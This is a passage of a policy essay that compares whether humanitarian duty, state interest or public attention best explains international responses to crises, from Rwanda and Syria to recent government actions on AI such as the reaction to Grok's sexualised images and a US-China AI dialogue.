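Beardsley and Schmidt (2012), in *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?*, examined more than 270 international crises between 1945 and 2002. They found that a crisis's severity and risk of escalation predicted the extent of the UN's involvement significantly better than permanent Security Council members' interests unrelated to keeping the peace. This is evidence that the Council does not act purely from self-interest, but weaker evidence for humanitarian duty, because a crisis that might escalate also endangers the Council's members.

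The best evidence for duty is a change in UN peacekeeping around 1999. Hultman (2013), in *UN peace operations and protection of civilians*, studied all internal armed conflicts from 1989 to 2006 and found that the UN was more likely to send a mission where the fighters attacked civilians heavily. The effect appeared mainly after 1999, when the Security Council first gave a mission an explicit mandate to protect civilians. Such conflicts were also more likely to get missions with robust mandates. A new norm would explain the timing, whereas it is hard to see why the great powers' material interests would have shifted towards attacked civilians in that particular year. But other things also changed around 1999, including the Council's reaction to its failures in Rwanda and Bosnia.

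There is also evidence that the size of a mission depends on who is on the Council. The ten non-permanent seats rotate regularly, and the presidency rotates monthly in alphabetical order, which is unrelated to how many people need protection. Inkstick, a security magazine, explains how the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Christopher Mikulaschek used this as a natural experiment and found that membership and the presidency are related to the size of peacekeeping operations.

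These studies mostly estimate the effect of one factor at a time, but states may act only when several motives coincide. In *Paths to intervention* (2015), Binder tested this on 31 severe humanitarian crises between 1991 and 2004. He scored each crisis from 0 to 1 on five conditions: the extent of the suffering, the effects on neighbouring countries, the target state's power to resist, the earlier involvement of international institutions, and media attention. He then looked for combinations of conditions that regularly occurred alongside a strong response, defined as sanctions, peacekeepers authorised to use force, or military intervention.

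The Council responded strongly to 13 of the 31 crises. In 11 of those 13, people were suffering greatly, international institutions were already heavily involved, and either the crisis was spilling over into neighbouring countries or the target state was too weak to resist. No condition was enough by itself. Where the response was limited, the target was usually powerful or had powerful friends.

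Media attention made little consistent difference. Binder counted articles in *The New York Times*, *The Times* of London and *Le Monde* before the Council acted. Russia's first war in Chechnya got heavy coverage, but the UN provided only humanitarian aid. Sierra Leone got almost no coverage but received the strongest kind of response. Three newspapers are a rough measure of what the public sees, though, and the study ends before social media became important.

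Overall, the studies suggest that suffering influences states more than a cynic would expect. They also suggest that states usually act on it only when the burden is acceptable or the crisis affects them too, which is much less than duty requires.

### Rwanda, Libya and Syria

Binder gives the UN's response to Rwanda the highest possible score, presumably because the Security Council authorised a French-led military force in June 1994. By then, Hutu extremists had been murdering members of the Tutsi minority for more than ten weeks. Fowler's *Strong Brand, Weak Norm* (2022) puts the number of Tutsi dead at about 500,000, and other estimates are higher. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country when the killing began, and on 21 April the Council voted to cut them to 270. If a scale records the strongest response regardless of when it came, it can count one of the UN's worst failures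 as a success.

Rwanda is also a problem for Gilligan and Stedman's analysis because most of the deaths came after the peacekeepers arrived, so those deaths cannot explain why the UN sent them. When they repeated the analysis without Rwanda and several similar cases, the estimated effect of deaths became larger but less precise.

Humanitarian duty does not explain how states responded to the Rwandan genocide in the spring of 1994. Their interests explain it better. Rwanda was small, poor and of little strategic importance to anyone who could have stopped the killing quickly, with the partial exception of France, which had supported the Hutu-led government. Intervention also looked dangerous. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers had died in a failed raid in Somalia, where the UN had intervened to get food to starving people. Fowler considers this experience decisive for the Security Council's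 response to Rwanda. Ten Belgian peacekeepers were murdered on the first full day of the genocide, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. A lack of public attention may have played a part, since few foreign journalists were in the country in the first weeks, but governments knew enough from their own diplomats and the UN's commander.

The UN Security Council acted within weeks in Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's forces began shooting protesters in February 2011, and by the end of the month the UN estimated that about 1,000 people had died. On 17 March, with government troops approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council authorised force to protect civilians, and air strikes began two days later. President Obama told Americans that inaction would have betrayed "our responsibilities to our fellow human beings" (quoted in Helal, 2014, *Justifying War and the Limits of Humanitarianism*).

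The danger to Benghazi was a good humanitarian reason to act, but Libya was also an unusually easy target. Gaddafi had a weak army and few allies, and the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone. Foreign aircraft could attack his tanks in open desert at little risk. European governments worried about refugees and oil, and Obama himself mentioned American strategic interests when he defended the intervention. Humanitarian duty, ease of intervention and self-interest all predict some response, so we can learn little from Libya about which explanation is right.

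Binder (2017), in *Why Does UN Humanitarian Intervention Remain Selective?*, contrasts the UN's strong action in Libya with its failure to act in Syria. Syria's war had killed more than 100,000 people by the summer of 2013, perhaps a hundred times as many as had died in Libya when the Security Council acted there. But Syria had a much stronger army, and its ally Russia could veto any resolution. Russia and China had also come to distrust interventions to protect civilians after the one in Libya helped to overthrow Gaddafi.

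On 21 August 2013, rockets containing the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, or over 1,400 by the American government's count. Within days the United States was preparing to bomb Syria. The British parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria agreed, and on 27 September the Security Council unanimously demanded their destruction. Inspectors supervised the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The war continued, and the UN later estimated that it killed more than 300,000 civilians in ten years.

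If states responded in proportion to lives at risk, the shells and bombs that caused nearly all the deaths should have drawn the larger response. There are several reasons why chemical weapons did instead:

1. **A clear ban.** Almost every state had accepted that nobody may use chemical weapons, so an attack was a breach whatever its scale. The duty to protect civilians from a civil war leaves open who must do what, which gives governments many excuses.
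2. **Self-interest.** States feared that the weapons might reach terrorists or that other armies would start using them. Obama had also said a year earlier that their use would cross a red line, so his credibility was at stake.
3. **Visible victims.** Videos showed rows of dead children without a wound on them.
4. **A limited remedy.** Inspectors can count and destroy a stockpile. Ending the war would have required a much larger effort, and Russia would not have agreed to it.

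An older case helps to separate these. In March 1988 Iraq killed thousands of Kurds with poison gas in the town of Halabja. The 1925 Geneva Protocol already banned such attacks, and photographs of the dead appeared around the world. But Iraq was fighting Iran, which the United States and many other governments considered the greater danger. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in that war without naming Iraq, and imposed no sanctions. A clear ban and visible victims were therefore not enough to bring sanctions when the great powers had reasons not to act. The ban may have grown stronger by 2013, because most states had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention by then.

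Helal concludes that the great powers' essential interests, rather than any atrocity, determined when they would act, whatever weapons were used. That explains why nobody stopped the war, but not why the sarin attack changed what those powers were willing to do. Russia still protected its ally, yet it helped to take away a weapon the ally wanted to keep. The ban on chemical weapons seems to have influenced which response the great powers could agree on, within the limits set by their interests.

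For AI, a ban on knowingly helping people make biological weapons resembles the ban on chemical weapons, while a general duty to reduce dangerous misuse resembles the duty to protect civilians. If Syria is a guide, states will find it easier to unite against a breach of the biological weapons ban than against a breach of the general duty.

### Threats to everyone

In Rwanda and Syria, the states that could have helped were mostly safe themselves. The political scientist Nathan Sears found that states usually do no better against threats to all of humanity, even though duty and self-preservation then both favour acting.

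*Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy centered on the survival of humanity rather than of any particular state. In his later dissertation, Sears asked why states so rarely adopt such a policy. He studied attempts at macrosecuritization, which means getting states to treat something as a threat to all humanity that calls for extraordinary action. His cases included the international control of atomic energy, the spread and prohibition of nuclear weapons, nuclear winter, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change, biodiversity loss and AI.

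The dissertation's abstract, reproduced in the online tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, identifies consensus or rivalry among the great powers as the central dynamic. There is no world government to act for humanity, so little happens unless these powers agree that the danger to everyone comes first. They tend not to agree when each frames the danger as a matter of national security, because the obvious remedy is then to get ahead of the rival.

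Atomic energy is the clearest example. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs before inspections began, and the Americans wanted inspections first. Each feared being at the other's mercy more than a world with many bombs, and within a few years both were testing them. In the more successful cases Sears describes, such as the ozone hole and the ban on biological weapons, the view that humanity was in danger had more influence.

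There are good reasons to doubt that framing explains so much. Rivalry might have caused both the nationalist language and the failure. Two governments that already distrust each other will talk about national security and refuse to disarm, and better language may not change that. The successes also tended to require little sacrifice from the great powers, and self-interest could explain each of them without any concern for humanity. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and the US government estimated that the country would gain from cutting those gases even if it acted alone. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let five states keep theirs. The United States gave up biological weapons when it already had nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union signed the ban and then cheated.

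The two ways of framing a threat may also overlap. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, writes that they are often intertwined in nuclear politics, since a state that ignores humanity's survival also undermines its own. An American president who fears an engineered pandemic can protect Americans and everyone else with the same policy. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer a somewhat different account of failure, based on nuclear weapons and climate change. They find that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, which suggests that officials come to see them as permanent conditions, not problems to solve.

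Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* whether the idea would safeguard humanity or globalise power. The concern about power is reasonable, because a government that claims to defend all of humanity can use that claim to justify almost anything, including control over countries that never asked for its protection.

Even so, Sears was probably right that rivalry is the main obstacle, whether it causes the rhetoric or results from it. If so, we should expect governments to accept common limits on AI mainly where those limits don't seem to help a rival.

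### Five responses to AI

The three explanations can also be applied to how states have reacted to AI. Two of the five cases below need some introduction.

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Around the start of January 2026, users began telling it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Many of the targets were women who had only shared a picture of themselves, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

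Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines a few days later. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general two days later and the European Commission before the end of the month. X restricted the feature in mid-January. The EU later amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that make such images, effective December 2026. The case is a useful contrast to dangerous misuse in the sense used here, because the harm to the victims was serious but there was no risk of mass death.

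The other case is an agreement between the United States and China. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. They planned another exchange by November. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The agreement commits both sides to talk but doesn't limit what either may build.

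The ratings in the table are our own judgements, not data from a published study. An explanation fits well if it would have led us to expect both a response and its approximate strength. It fits partly if it accounts for only one of these, or weakly for both, and poorly if it accounts for neither.

| Case | What states did | Humanitarian duty | Interest | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images, January 2026 | Three blocked Grok; others investigated or changed the law | Poorly: few lives were at risk | Partly: no threat to the state, but acting against a foreign company was cheap | Well: the victims were visible and identifiable |
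| Tumbler Ridge, from February 2026 | Canada threatened to legislate; British Columbia sued OpenAI | Partly: people had died, but far fewer than in other neglected dangers | Partly: no threat to the state, but action was cheap | Well: ministers reacted when the press revealed the earlier ban |
| American export-control order, June 2026 | Required a licence for foreigners' access to two models | Poorly: little public evidence of danger to life | Well: it was aimed at foreigners and cost the government little | Poorly: there were no victims |
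| Rules on biological misuse | California, the EU and others made developers assess and plan for the risk | Partly: the most lives are at stake, but the rules are mild | Well: a pandemic would reach the state's own people, and the rules are cheap | Partly: the lack of victims fits mild rules, but not why there are any |
| US and China dialogue, September 2026 | Agreed to talk and to report incidents | Partly: the danger is shared, but talking protects few people by itself | Well: both sides fear a crisis, and talking is cheap | Partly: it followed much-publicised AI incidents, but no identified deaths |

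Humanitarian duty is the weakest explanation of which threats states respond to. By mid-January, three countries had blocked Grok over images that undressed women in photographs. For biological misuse, which could kill millions, the maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation. Attention explains this difference well, because the women in the photographs could describe what had happened to them, while nobody knows who would die in a future epidemic.

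State interest seems to best explain which threats states respond to, but partly because it is such a flexible explanation. Governments seldom act when they think the sacrifice would be too great, so almost any response can look like a small sacrifice afterwards. A fairer test would specify beforehand what a state stood to gain and how much it would be willing to sacrifice.

Five cases are too few to settle the matter, and they have other limits. States acted in all five, so the table has the same flaw that Gilligan and Stedman found in early research on peacekeeping. We would also need to know about warnings that governments received and ignored, most of which are secret. The responses came from governments with different laws, and a regulator in London may have acted simply because it had a statute about intimate images and none about pathogens. The cases were also rated after the outcomes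 were known, which makes it easy to find an explanation that fits.

No case has yet properly tested whether states act out of duty. AI has not helped anyone kill thousands of people, and experts disagree about how likely it is to do so. A government that passes mild rules may therefore be indifferent to the victims, or it may believe that the risk is small. The most informative case would be a credible, confidential warning that a model was helping someone prepare an attack on a distant country of no strategic importance. A state moved by duty would act on the warning even if that somewhat harmed its own AI industry, while a state moved only by self-interest or public attention would probably do little until the attack was in the news.

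Researchers could prepare for a better test by keeping a register of serious AI incidents and warnings, including those that led to no response. Before learning what governments had done, independent experts could estimate how many lives were at risk in each case. Researchers could then count the press coverage that preceded any response, as Binder did.

### What states have to justify

Defenders of humanitarian norms can reply that these comparisons are too strict a test. Even if a norm does not determine whether a state acts, it can determine what the state has to justify, and having to justify something can change what the state does.

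There is some evidence that humanitarian duty helps explain which threats states respond to. Hultman explains her results by arguing that the Security Council protects civilians partly to preserve its own legitimacy and credibility. If she is right, states have an interest in fulfilling a widely accepted duty because their reputation depends on it. The governments involved in Syria behaved as though they had a reputation to protect. Russia never defended the use of sarin and instead blamed the rebels for the attack. Having agreed that such attacks were intolerable, it would have found it awkward to oppose destroying the weapons. Similarly, American officials in 1994 would have had no reason to avoid the word "genocide" if they had thought it carried no obligation.

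The reply is weaker if states can satisfy the norm with words alone. American officials avoided the word, and then did not intervene. Fowler argues that the responsibility to protect has become a strong brand with little content. He finds that UN resolutions mentioning it since 2005 have almost always referred to a state's responsibility for its own people, and hardly ever to what other states must do. A government can endorse such a norm without committing itself to act abroad. The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute if both compliance and excuses for breaches count as evidence that the norm works. It is convincing only where the need for an excuse led a state to do something it would otherwise have avoided, as may have happened with Syria's chemical weapons.

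Norms about AI are at an earlier stage. In June the American government restricted Anthropic's models without explaining why, which it could do because neither law nor custom clearly required an explanation. A government that ignores a laboratory's warning about a dangerous model can usually stay silent too. Welsh's minimum duty, to investigate credible warnings and deliberate about them, would be easier to enforce if a government also had to record its reasons for doing nothing and show them to its legislature, in private if necessary. Officials might still do nothing, but they would know that someone could read their reasons after an attack.
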